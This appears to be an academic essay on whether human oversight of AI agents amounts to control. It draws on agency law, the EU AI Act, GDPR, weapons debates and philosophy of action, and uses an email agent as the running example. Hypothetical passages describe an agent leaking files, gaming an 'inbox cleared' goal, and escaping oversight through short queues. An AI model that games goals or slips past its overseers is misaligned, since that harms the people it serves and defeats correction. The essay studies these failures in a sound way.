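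A contract can also remove the right to control an agent. DeMott describes a coin collector who consigned his collection to the auction house Sotheby's and said he had told it not to involve a certain expert. Sotheby's consulted the expert anyway. The court found no breach, because the contract gave Sotheby's complete discretion over whom to consult. A developer's instructions can similarly limit a user's control over an AI agent if they take priority over the user's instructions.

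A group leader can be bound by a contract that she privately forbade her human assistant to make, if her own conduct led the other party to believe that he had authority. For software, Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law on automated contracting, under which the user of a system is responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. The group leader could therefore be liable for a deal that she had prohibited and had no chance to stop.

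### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those for hiring, credit scoring and university admissions, as well as safety components in some regulated products. An agent that only sorts letters and arranges meetings would probably not count as high-risk, but one that ranked applicants for a doctoral programme could.

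The article lists what overseers must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances. Here the abilities are sorted by what they contribute, with the correspondence agent as the illustration:

| Ability | Contribution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits | Prevention, if she uses it to decide what to delegate | She keeps refusals to students for herself. |
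| Monitor its operation | None alone, but interruption and repair depend on it | She notices an unusual number of refusals. |
| Interpret its output correctly | Prevention, if she reads it before anything happens | She sees that "low priority" includes students. |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard its output | Prevention | She answers the journalist herself. |
| Reverse its output | Repair | She reinstates a cancelled meeting. |
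| Stop it | Interruption | She halts the agent halfway through the inbox. |

Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Like understanding, monitoring and interpreting the system, this awareness changes nothing unless the overseer acts. Overseers can act by refusing to use the system, by disregarding, overriding or reversing its output, or by stopping it.

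Nothing in this list requires a human to agree before each output takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, therefore classify oversight under the Act as corrective, meaning that the system produces its output by default and a human outside the process can prevent or change it. They add that the human needs a place from which to intervene and must also be prepared and able to do so effectively. Article 14 does require prior approval in one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border work.

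The wording fits systems that advise people better than systems that act. A recruiter can disregard a poor score because it has not yet affected the candidate. If an agent writes an email to a student, the group leader can disregard it only while it is a draft. Once the student has read it, the group leader has to reverse it, if that is possible. The same article may therefore let an overseer prevent the effects of one product but only try to repair those of another.

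Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This addresses the problem of the fund directors, because an overseer without authority would not satisfy the requirement. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use when they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products.

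An employer can give someone authority by signing a letter, but understanding is harder to provide. Reed and colleagues give several reasons why it may be missing. Developers may keep a risk confidential or not know about it, and other risks arise only when one company's model is combined with another company's software. The organisation using the system then has a duty to manage a risk that nobody has described to it.

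Legal texts are good evidence of what a society demands and whom it intends to hold responsible, but poor evidence that anyone can meet the demand. Parliament can require an overseer to interpret outputs correctly without knowing whether people can do so for eight hours a day. Experiments in which reviewers miss errors are better evidence on that question than any statute. Manheim and Homewood complain that the Act assumes, without offering evidence, that oversight makes AI decisions possible to regulate. They also fear that a human in the loop may become what the legal scholar Riikka Koulu called an "empty procedural shell".

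According to Reed and colleagues, lawmakers also assume that the people responsible for an activity know its risks and can control them. If either part of this assumption is false, a regulator can still fine the firm. The fine may give the firm a reason to use fewer agents or buy better ones, but it doesn't give the employee overseeing the agents any new power over them.

### Who made the decision

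Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read this as requiring a human in the loop, so that no such decision is made without a human contribution. Under that reading, an overseer who could have stopped an automatic refusal but did nothing would not meet the requirement.

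Having a person sign whatever the computer proposes may not satisfy a legal requirement for human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Having a person at the lender did not settle the matter, because the score could determine the outcome before that person considered it.

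The reasoning matters for approval gates. Suppose an agent ranks 200 applicants for a doctoral place and the group leader approves its shortlist without opening the other files. She is in the loop in Baum and Laux's causal sense, because the shortlist has no effect without her approval. A court might still conclude, by analogy with SCHUFA, that the ranking determined who was rejected. She would have a stronger case that she made the decision if she regularly departed from the ranking for her own reasons.

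Article 22 has exceptions, for example where a contract makes automation necessary or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then at least ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. These rights let a rejected applicant seek correction after the decision has been made. The applicant never chose the system and has no say in how it runs, unlike a principal in agency law, who has a right to control the agent for her own purposes.

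### Judgment or control over weapons

Governments have argued over these words most openly in debates about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many other governments and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which philosophers have since developed into a theory.

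The choice of noun matters because a commander can finish exercising judgment before the weapon acts. She may study the area, the target and the likely presence of civilians, and then launch a weapon that nobody can recall. US officials have explained that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon, so such a launch could satisfy the directive, but it would fail the interim-instructions test from the moment of launch. The group leader would be in a comparable position if she spent a day writing careful instructions and then let the agent run for a week where she could not reach it.

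Countries negotiating under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have worked on a draft that asks for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Their expert group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in late 2026. The drafters used both "judgement" and "control", which made the text easier to accept for governments that favoured either word, but they left open how much a commander must still be able to do after launching a weapon.

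## Whether the power to intervene is control when it is not used

Agency law counts a principal's right to give instructions as control even if she never uses it. This is little help to a research-group leader who wants to know whether her correspondence is under control on a day when she hasn't touched it. Philosophers have written a lot about people who could step in and don't, mostly to work out what an action is or when somebody deserves blame. Much, but not all, of this work is useful to an overseer.

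### The driver who leaves the wheel alone

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is something a person does, rather than something that merely happens to her body, when she is guiding it as it happens. He rejected the usual view that a movement is an action if the right kind of cause came before it. On that view, flipping a switch is an action because the person wants light and believes the switch will provide it.

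*Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) defends Frankfurt with a case from Donald Davidson. A climber is holding another man on a rope and forms the intention to let go. The intention makes him so nervous that he loses his grip. His intention causes exactly the movement he intended, yet he does not let go intentionally, because he has lost control of his hand. Something similar can happen to a principal. Suppose the group leader tells her agent to reduce her meetings, and the agent confuses two names and insults a collaborator, who cancels three meetings. Her instruction caused the result she wanted, but she did not control it.

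Frankfurt's own example is a driver coasting downhill who never touches the controls because he is satisfied with the car's speed and direction. Frankfurt says the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because the driver "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so more or less effectively. This is standby control, which means being able and ready to intervene in a process while leaving it alone as long as it goes well.

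The readiness to intervene has to belong to the person. Frankfurt noted that people's pupils also adjust to changing light, but nobody guides their own pupils. An AI agent that retries a failed booking makes the same sort of adjustment. This may be very useful, but it does not mean the group leader is guiding the booking.

Alfred Mele objected that the driver could not be satisfied with his coasting unless he had some desire or intention about it, and that this desire or intention may be what causes him to coast. Di Nucci replies that the driver may intend only to get home, and that he lets the coasting continue because it doesn't interfere with that. If Mele is right, standby control over 320 replies a day might require the group leader to have a desire or intention about each one. Di Nucci's view requires less, since she needs only some general goals and a readiness to act when a reply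 threatens one, though she then has to recognise the threat.

*The Coast is Not Clear* (Carter, 2023) sets out two further objections from Mele. In the first, a mind-reading demon would paralyse the driver if he ever decided to intervene. He never does, so the demon stays idle, and Mele concludes that the driver coasts purposively even though he was in no position to intervene. This may be a good objection to a theory of action. For oversight, however, the case suggests that the power to intervene matters even when it is not used, because the demon has the same effect as a disconnected stop button. Perhaps the driver is still doing something when he coasts, but that gives a pedestrian at the bottom of the hill no reason to feel safer.

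In 1969, Frankfurt used a similar hidden intervener to argue that people can be responsible for what they could not have avoided doing. Di Nucci argues in another paper that this argument is incompatible with Frankfurt's later account of guidance.

Mele's other driver is reckless, with working brakes but a resolve to keep coasting whatever happens. Carter answers that being prepared to intervene just means being able to, and that even this driver might brake if he saw his family standing in the road. That is plausible, but it erases the difference between being ready to intervene and being able to. An overseer who has decided to let everything through has the same stop button as one who reads the queue, but they differ in how bad a reply would have to be before they pressed it.

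### Which seat the overseer is in

In their theory of moral responsibility, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish guidance control from regulative control. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, illustrates both with a driver who turns right in a car that works normally. The driver has guidance control because he actually steers the car, and regulative control because he could have steered it elsewhere. If the steering had a hidden fault that would send the car right whichever way he turned the wheel, he would lose regulative control. But if he turned right himself and the fault played no part, he would keep guidance control, because he would be steering exactly as before. Fischer adds that a driving instructor with a second set of controls could take the place of the fault, if she would have forced the car right as soon as the learner tried anything else.

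Fischer and Ravizza conclude that responsibility requires only guidance control, which a learner driver has while steering, even with no alternative to the route taken. The AI agent is like the learner, since it writes and sends the replies. The overseer is like an instructor with a second set of pedals, who has no control over the car if those pedals don't work. She therefore needs a working stop button even if she never has to press it, because while she does nothing, all of her control consists in what she could do.

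Fischer also has an account of people who do nothing. In a case he calls "Shark", John sees a child struggling in the sea and walks on because he can't be bothered to help. He doesn't know that sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer holds John responsible for not trying to save the child but not for failing to save it. A person has guidance control of such a failure only if her inaction comes from a process in her that responds to reasons and the outcome would have been different if she had acted.

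A group leader who finds the leaked manuscript in her sent folder in the evening is in John's position. If the manuscript is still waiting in a ten-minute queue, pressing "stop" would work, so she meets the second condition. Whether she meets the first depends on why she didn't press it. She controlled her failure to stop it if she saw the attachment and let it go out because checking was a nuisance, but presumably not if she was asleep.

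If the group leader was teaching, she may still be responsible because of an earlier choice. Fischer discusses Randolph Clarke's case of Sam, who promises to babysit and forgets. Clarke holds Sam responsible for not turning up because Sam is responsible for forgetting. The group leader may likewise be to blame for switching on a ten-minute queue and then leaving to teach for two hours. But even if she is to blame, she had no control during those two hours.

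The first condition is also too lenient for overseers. Fischer asks only for "moderate" responsiveness: the person must recognise a coherent range of reasons and act on at least one of them in some possible situation. He requires no more than this because weak-willed people still deserve blame. A group leader who recognises a leak, an insult and a double booking as reasons to stop a reply, but would get up from her chair only for the leak, could meet this condition. An overseer should come closer to what Fischer calls "strong" responsiveness, acting whenever she has sufficient reason to.

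### Control held in reserve

The political philosopher Philip Pettit sets a lower standard for control than Frankfurt does. He argues that a horse with slack reins is still under its rider's control, because the rider can pull on them. He is answering defenders of free markets, who sometimes say that people are free when the government gives them free rein. Pettit is concerned with domination, and he holds that a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, however unlikely the master is to change his mind, because everything the slave does depends on the master's permission.

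Critics have objected that any large enough group of people could combine to overpower any individual, so this standard seems to put everybody under everybody else's control. Pettit's standard has a similarly odd result in the group leader's case. Her university's computing department could switch off her agent, so it would seem to hold control over her correspondence in reserve, even if nobody there knows that the agent exists.

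Pettit's standard fits the complaint of someone who lives under another person's power. A student the agent has turned away has a different complaint, which is that nobody was going to correct the decision. To correct it, the overseer has to notice the problem, be able to change the outcome, be ready to do so, and have enough time. The table applies these conditions to a group leader who reads the sent folder each evening and to the computing department.

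| Case | Notices | Able | Ready | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting booked for the wrong week | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manuscript sent to a journalist | Yes | Only before it goes out | Yes | No |
| Refusals that fall mostly on students | No | Yes | Yes | For later requests |
| Department that could switch off the agent | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Frankfurt's driver meets all four conditions, but the group leader meets them only for the meeting. For Pettit, power alone is enough for control, so the leader would also control the refusals, even though she does not know they are happening.

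### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) turns "meaningful human control", the phrase from the weapons debate, into a theory by extending Fischer and Ravizza's conditions from a single mind to an arrangement of people and machines. It starts with an operator in the loop who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. She contributes to the result, but she may lack both the information and the options to do anything else.

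Their first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts those reasons depend on. They take the test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In their example, someone watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final goes to make coffee. While she is away, rain stops play and the BBC starts showing the previous year's final. She comes back, sees Federer reach match point and switches off, sure that he has won. Play later resumes, and Federer does win. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she would have believed the same thing if he had lost. On Nozick's account she did not know that he had won, because a person knows something only if she would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false.

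The same pair of conditionals can apply to an AI agent. Suppose a journalist asks for a paper, and the group leader wants the agent to send it only if it has already been published.

| Agent | Paper unpublished | Paper published |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks her reason | Withholds it | Sends it |
| Has a ban on attachments | Withholds it | Withholds it |
| Sends whatever people ask for | Sends it | Sends it |

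In a month when journalists ask only for unpublished papers, the first two agents behave identically, but only the first tracks her reason. The ban may still be the better choice because it stops the leak without relying on the agent's judgment, but it applies regardless of the fact she cares about.

A system can produce good results without tracking the right reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, seemingly very well. It was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The group leader has the same difficulty with her agent's record. If the agent has refused twelve requests that came at short notice, it may be protecting her mornings, favouring people who plan ahead or favouring senior people. All three reasons fit the refusals,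 and she can tell which one applies only from cases where they would lead to different replies.

Tracing, the second condition, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders are supposed to answer for it but do not know its limits. Neither group meets both requirements, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control. The same could be true of a mail agent if its developer knows that it handles urgent requests badly but the group leader, who apologises to the students, does not know this.

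Neither condition requires anyone to act while the system runs. Some writers on weapons insist that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, because they think a person can control an attack from a distance and in advance. They also reject the opposite view, that a commander does enough by following existing targeting procedures. Before launching, she would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with it and whether her staff could switch it off quickly. A procedure can require these judgments, but she may not be able to make them.

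Meaningful human control does not guarantee good conduct either. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, since the weapon serves her reasons and she understands what it will do.

### Near and distant reasons

Mecacci and Santoni De Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, sort reasons by how far they are from the action in time and how general they are. Their example is a dual-mode vehicle, which a person can drive or leave to drive itself. A near reason might be to brake for a pedestrian, and a distant one might be the plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The car may brake, merge and give way correctly at every moment and still fail to carry out that plan.

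Baum and colleagues explain the refusals to students in terms of near and distant reasons. The agent responds correctly to a near reason, that a slot is taken, but over the week it fails to respond to a distant one, the group leader's commitment to supervising her students. They describe the same failure with confidential work, where the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript half a dozen times, each time to a suitable colleague who has asked for it, until the manuscript is circulating more widely than the group leader would have allowed.

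Standby control is weak here because an overseer who is ready to stop the agent is waiting for a bad message, and in both cases one may never come. Baum and colleagues propose stating the distant reasons before the agent starts, which changes what the overseer does and not just how carefully she does it.

### Whose reasons, and who can stop it

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system should track. They may be those of users, designers, programmers or legislators. An agent that follows its developer's wishes when they conflict with the group leader's could therefore be under meaningful human control, but not under the group leader's control.

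Baum and colleagues report Herman Veluwenkamp's argument that a system should track normative reasons, which count for or against an action whether or not they motivate anyone. Otherwise it would only follow whatever its principal happened to want. But some normative reasons may apply to everyone. If an agent helps a student in distress because anyone ought to, tracking this reason does not show who controls the agent.

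Baum and colleagues answer that most of the relevant reasons come from roles. The group leader has to protect this manuscript because she belongs to this institute, and has to make time for these students because she supervises them. This works for her, but they accept that the theory then covers only systems with a principal in such a role. It also gives the agent no way to decide what to do when her roles conflict. If a student needs an hour on the day a funder expects a report, the agent will track one of her reasons whichever task it puts first.

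A deeper worry is that a system might track people's reasons even if no one can stop it. For example, a mail agent could respond perfectly to the group leader's reasons, both near and distant. She might understand the agent well and accept that she must answer for it, yet be unable to stop it. The agent would still seem to satisfy both tracking and tracing.

The overseer's wish that the agent stop is itself one of her reasons, so a defender could reply that an agent that tracked her reasons would stop. But she could then stop it only while the tracking worked, and she most needs to stop it when the tracking has failed. A car whose brakes depended on its engine would have the same defect. In Pettit's terms, the overseer would have her way by the agent's leave.

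Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly answer this by saying that tracing calls for people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" against unwanted outcomes. But someone could take those steps before the system starts and be unable to intervene once it is running. Neither condition guarantees what Frankfurt's driver has, a brake that works whether or not the car is doing what he wants.

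### Responsibility gaps and control gaps

Much of this literature grew out of a worry about blame. Suppose a machine that has learned its behaviour harms someone. Its makers could not predict what it would do and its user could not prevent it, so nobody seems to have had the control that blame requires, yet it seems that somebody should answer for the harm. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Passing a law may not close the gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of civil liability require little more than causing the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A law under which someone is held responsible without any of these may be unfair and hard to enforce.

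Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, some harms are nobody's fault, and people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the others. They think the real problem is a control gap, which exists when a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable. Baum and colleagues adopt this idea and describe the task as building systems with an acceptable level of risk rather than finding someone to blame.

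Either gap can be closed without closing the other. If the university declares the group leader answerable for everything her agent sends, there is somebody to blame, but the agent still makes about three errors a day. If she blocks attachments, she removes the risk of one serious kind of leak without settling who would have been responsible for it.

"Control gap" is a slightly misleading name, however. A well-built bridge poses an acceptable risk although nobody can intervene in how it carries its load. An AI agent could in principle become safe enough in the same way, leaving no control gap even though no human could change what it does next. Its users might reasonably be content with a reliable agent, but its reliability would not settle whether they controlled it.

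### A week without errors

Suppose two group leaders use the same agent for a week in which it makes no mistakes. Both check the queue of outgoing replies every half hour, and both would recognise 60% of the errors they saw. The first has the agent hold each reply for 45 minutes, so she sees all of them before they go out. The second has it hold them for ten minutes and sees about a third in time. Neither presses "stop" all week, and the records of what the agent sent are identical.

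If errors had occurred, the first overseer would have recognised 60% of them in time and the second about 20%. By Frankfurt's reasoning, the first had more control over that week's correspondence, although neither intervened. Frankfurt gave no figure for "more or less effectively", and a single figure probably wouldn't suit errors as different as a misplaced comma and a leaked manuscript. But unused power can be control, and how much depends on what the overseer would have noticed and managed to change.

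Frankfurt stipulated that his driver was prepared and able to intervene, but nobody can assume the same of an employee in her fourth month of watching an agent that is nearly always right. The 60% here is invented, and getting a real figure requires putting errors in front of overseers and counting how many they stop.

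## Rival accounts of how oversight relates to control

Even if that test showed that the research-group leader stops 60% of her agent's errors, writers on AI would still disagree about whether she controls the agent. Some define control by when and how a person acts, others by whether she gets the result she intended, and a few doubt that anyone controls such agents at all.

A single misdirected email is enough to compare these accounts. Suppose a collaborator and a journalist share a surname. The collaborator asks for an unpublished manuscript, and the agent attaches it to a reply addressed to the journalist. The reply waits in a queue for ten minutes before it is sent. In one case, the group leader sees it in the queue and stops it. In the other, she is teaching and finds it in the sent folder hours later, after the journalist has read the manuscript.

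### Control before and during, oversight afterwards

Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" to cover both control and oversight. Control, in their narrow sense, is operational and takes place before or during use, while oversight is either a matter of policy and governance or takes place after the event.

They then divide oversight by how involved people are and by what it achieves. It is active if people monitor or test the system, and passive if nobody is continually involved. Red-teaming is active and preventive because testers try to trick the agent, for example into leaking a file, before anyone relies on it. An alarm that goes off when a reply looks unusual is preventive but passive. A student's right to appeal to a human is remedial. A report on a near miss neither prevents nor repairs anything at the time, but it may help people avoid the next one.

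Their main claim is that oversight can prevent a failure only by triggering control. The testers may discover that the agent leaks manuscripts, but it will go on leaking them until somebody blocks attachments. At 2:06 the group leader exercises oversight when she notices the wrong address, and control when she presses "stop". At six she can still notice the address, but she can no longer stop the email.

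Timing does not cleanly separate control from oversight. Red-teaming counts as oversight, yet it happens before deployment, as much of control does. Manheim and Homewood define anomaly detection as preventive but then list it among the methods that work after the event. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put monitoring and interruption under preventive control and treat recovery separately, but they also point out that preparations for recovery begin before the failure. A backup, for example, is made before a failure and used after it, so it is hard to classify by timing.

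Manheim and Homewood's documentation scheme avoids some of this trouble, because a firm has to describe each method as well as name it. Here is how the group leader might fill it in for her queue:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Method | Ten-minute delay on every reply |
| Timing and type | During operation, human control |
| Risks addressed | Wrong recipients, confidential attachments, brusque refusals |
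| Human involvement | She checks the queue every half hour |
| Conditions for it to work | She is at her desk, and the error shows in a single reply |
| Ways it can fail | Teaching, tiredness, replies that leave between checks |
| Review | Every month, and whenever the provider changes the model |

Anyone who reads the form can see that a check every half hour is too infrequent for a ten-minute delay. The review matters too, because a method can stop working when the system is used differently. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on a passenger who can take the wheel, which fails if someone uses the car to transport children.

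They put the burden of proof on whoever builds or deploys the system. A firm has to argue that its method is sufficient for a particular risk, and saying that there is a human in the loop is not such an argument. They think that for some systems no existing method would be sufficient, for two reasons. First, when a language model changes a large program, tests can check the result, but a person watching the changes cannot supervise them meaningfully, because even the program's developers often don't know what a change will affect. Second, some future systems may pose risks that nobody has thought of, and a firm cannot match a method to a risk it hasn't identified.

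The second argument is weaker than it seems. Nobody can list everything a new employee might do wrong either, but a spending limit caps the loss from a foolish purchase whether or not anyone foresaw it. Blocking attachments likewise stops a leak, whether it's caused by a shared surname, a forged request or something nobody predicted. Such limits make the agent less useful, and an agent with wide access would need many of them. Manheim and Homewood offer no test for which systems are beyond supervision, so their claim is best read as a warning against assuming that some method of supervision must exist.

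### Control as getting what one set out to get

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals can't be foregone conclusions. Someone who wants the sun to rise gets her wish every morning, but she does not control the sun. A lottery winner was not in control of winning either, because she won by luck.

This definition doesn't require people to command the things they rely on. A delivery company sets routes and pay while its drivers decide how to drive, and if the parcels reliably arrive on time, the company is in control of its deliveries. Similarly, the group leader might control whether her collaborators get an answer within a day without controlling what the answers say. Chin and colleagues think people could keep control of what they care about even if they had no direct control over AI systems.

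They list four conditions for being in control, and each can fail.

People must be able to set goals and change them. A patient in a coma can do neither. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can save most of his holiday by booking a later flight, but he loses it if he won't consider any flight except the one he is about to miss.

They also need a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention. A truck driver may be dazzled by the sun, see ice but keep his speed, or brake and find that the brakes have failed. Similarly, at 2:06 the group leader might overlook the reply, mistake the surname for her collaborator's, or press "stop" on a frozen screen.

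The control loop must have requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to handle whatever disturbs it. It can lack that capacity because too many small problems arrive at once or because nobody is on duty. In 2014 the Swiss air force worked only during office hours, and Switzerland had to call on the French and Italians when an incident happened outside them. A group leader whose agent answers mail all night has a similar gap, because the agent keeps working while the leader is off duty.

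Finally, the goals of the parts must fit those of the whole. A driver who earns a bonus for scanning each parcel at the right address can scan the parcel there and then keep it. Similarly, an agent told to clear the inbox might count the collaborator's request as dealt with once it has sent a reply, no matter who received it.

The last two conditions often conflict, because rules that constrain an agent also reduce the range of situations it can handle. Chin and colleagues cite Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which more control in one place tends to mean less in another. For example, if the group leader reads every draft email, she will control her mail but may lose control of her research.

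The same failure can sometimes be diagnosed under more than one of the four conditions. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed on a cold morning. This can be described as a lack of capacity, because the seal could not cope with the cold, or as a conflict of goals, because NASA was under pressure to launch often, which conflicted with launching safely. Chin and colleagues accept both descriptions and say the better one depends on what the investigator wants to find out.

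On this account, control is always someone's control of a particular goal. The *Titanic*'s survivors, for example, lost control of their luggage and their arrival date but kept their lives. By six o'clock, the group leader has lost control of whether her manuscript stays confidential. She may still control whether she publishes it first, if journalists who receive confidential manuscripts can generally be persuaded to wait.

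The definition's weakness is that people can gain control by wanting less. Chin and colleagues let what counts as plausible and reliable depend on the context and on whoever sets the goal. Suppose the group leader gives up on confidentiality and resolves to leak no more than one manuscript a month. If she reliably manages that, she is in control of her new goal, although the agent has not changed. Chin and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that replacing a good, attainable goal with a worse one is itself a failure if it threatens a higher goal. This answer works only while she still cares about confidential research, because otherwise the change threatens no higher goal.

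Chin and colleagues also differ from Manheim and Homewood about who has control. Suppose the provider has trained the agent so well that it almost never misdirects anything, and the group leader never looks at the queue. On Manheim and Homewood's account, the training is control that the provider exercised in advance. For Chin and colleagues, the group leader can be in control because she chose a dependable means to her goal, just as the delivery company chose its drivers.

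### Doubts about having control, or wanting it

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, doubts that control is a single thing. It can be more or less direct. For example, a passenger may steer a car by telling the driver where to go. It can also be more or less robust. A group leader might catch a wrong address on a quiet afternoon but miss it during exams. Nyholm lists five dimensions of control: whether the thing follows a person's values or instructions, whether the person understands it, whether they can monitor it, how well they can intervene, and whether they can change or stop it.

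Different people may each have part of the control over an agent. The agent's provider probably understands the model better than the group leader does, her university's computing department may be able to switch the agent off, and only she knows which of the two people with that surname should have the manuscript. This account describes the situation well, but it gives no rule for adding up the parts, so it can't be used to decide whether she has enough control.

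Nyholm also questions whether more control is always better. He cites an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a self-driving car obeys a passenger's order to stop in the middle of a highway and causes a crash. Stopping an email agent can cause milder problems of the same kind. If the group leader halts her agent while it is rescheduling a meeting of twelve people, six of them may turn up on the old date.

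Nyholm argues that some control may be bad in itself. Self-control is widely admired, while controlling another adult is usually wrong. A robot that looks and behaves like a person therefore creates a dilemma, because it may be unsafe without control, but complete control over it would symbolise dominating a human being. He advises against building such robots without a strong reason. An email agent has no face and writes in its user's name, so it better fits another of his suggestions, that some AI systems extend their users' agency. Controlling the agent would then be a kind of self-control, and the leak would be a little like blurting out a secret.

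Chin and colleagues report a reply from the philosopher Daniela Vacek, who thinks people should want limited yet considerable control over AI instead of complete control. Vacek also denies that controlling other people is wrong by default. The head of a research project may insist that its members work on the project and meet its standards, but she may not control their religion or their weekends. Vacek's reply greatly weakens Nyholm's dilemma. However, it leaves "considerable" undefined, and a group leader deciding between a ten-minute and a 45-minute queue needs to know how much control that means.

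The engineer Edward Lee denies that people ever had control over technology. In *Are We Losing Control?* (Lee, 2021), he argues against the belief that technology results from deliberate design. He quotes a French philosopher who observed that boat builders in Brittany copy the fishing boats that come back, while badly made ones sink before anybody copies them, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. Lee thinks software develops in a similar way, with engineers supplying the mutations and users doing much of the selecting. In *Are We In Control?* (Lee, 2024), he argues that even entirely ethical design decisions would give little assurance about the results. He thinks people can only nudge the process, though gentle nudges can still change its direction.

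The supertanker example weakens Lee's argument, because if tugs can reliably nudge a ship into port, then the harbour controls where it docks by Chin and colleagues' definition. Lee is also writing about humanity and technology as a whole, so his claim doesn't imply that one person cannot stop one email. His evolutionary account does apply to her on a small scale. If students learn that her agent answers messages marked "urgent", they will mark everything urgent, and the rule she wrote in March will stop working within two months.

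Watson and Brezovec, whose self-published 2025 book Chin and colleagues discuss, go further. Drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, they see social systems as self-reproducing, so outsiders can only "perturb" a system, never command it. They recommend "attunement", which means learning how a system works and intervening in ways that fit its logic. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they call control, because a company does much the same thing when it shapes its drivers' behaviour with bonuses and rules. They think the disagreement is largely about framing.

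Watson and Brezovec's description fits instructions well. The group leader can write "be careful with manuscripts", but the effect depends on how the model processes those words. The description fits poorly for a mail server that rejects every attachment, because the server works without her being attuned to anything.

### Where the system ends

Manheim and Homewood describe a production line on which a machine makes a product and a human inspector passes or rejects it. If the system is only the machine, the inspector acts after it has finished, and rejecting a product is after-the-fact oversight. If the system also includes the inspector, there is a human in the loop and the same rejection is control.

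Suppose a machine makes 1,000 parts, 20 of them faulty, and an inspector rejects 15 of the faulty ones and no good ones. The machine's error rate is 2% whatever the inspector does. The factory ships 985 parts, five of them faulty, so its error rate is about 0.5%. Both figures are correct, but a manager who looks only at the second has less reason to repair the machine. For this sort of reason, Manheim and Homewood say the choice of boundary is more than a matter of notation. They leave that choice to management, provided management states clearly how the supervision works.

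That gives management a lot of freedom in defining the system. Suppose customers send back four of the five faulty parts and the factory replaces them. A manager could count the customers as part of the system and announce that it corrects 19 errors out of 20. If the boundary can always move outwards, every repair counts as control within some system, and a firm can advertise human control by defining its system broadly enough.

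The distinction between control and correction is less arbitrary if it depends on when the harm occurs. If a factory inspector checks stamped parts for car brakes, the inspector can catch a defective part before it hurts a driver. If the owner is worried about wasted steel, the inspection comes too late, because the steel was wasted when the machine stamped the defective part. However the process is diagrammed, the inspector has control over injuries but can only count the wasted steel.

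The same problem comes up inside AI systems. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may include an unacceptable answer that the model then drops. This looks like correction after the fact if the system is only the part that produced the first idea. Manheim and Homewood prefer to treat the whole reasoning model as the system and call the filtering control. If the test is whether harm has occurred, they are right wherever the danger lies in the answer, because nobody has yet acted on the dropped one.

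The group leader's queue works like the inspector. The agent has finished acting by 2:01, so if we count only the agent as the system, the group leader's intervention at 2:06 is a correction after the fact. If we also count the queue and the group leader as part of the system, the same intervention is control. The journalist's inbox is outside the system in both cases.

### Whether the dispute is about words

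One way to test whether people disagree only about a word is to stop using it and see what disagreement remains. Without "control" and "oversight", everyone discussed here could agree that the group leader recognised a wrong address at 2:06, pressed a button that worked and kept the manuscript from the journalist, and that at six she couldn't get it back. Much of Manheim and Homewood's disagreement with Chin and colleagues then disappears, as does most of the disagreement with Watson and Brezovec.

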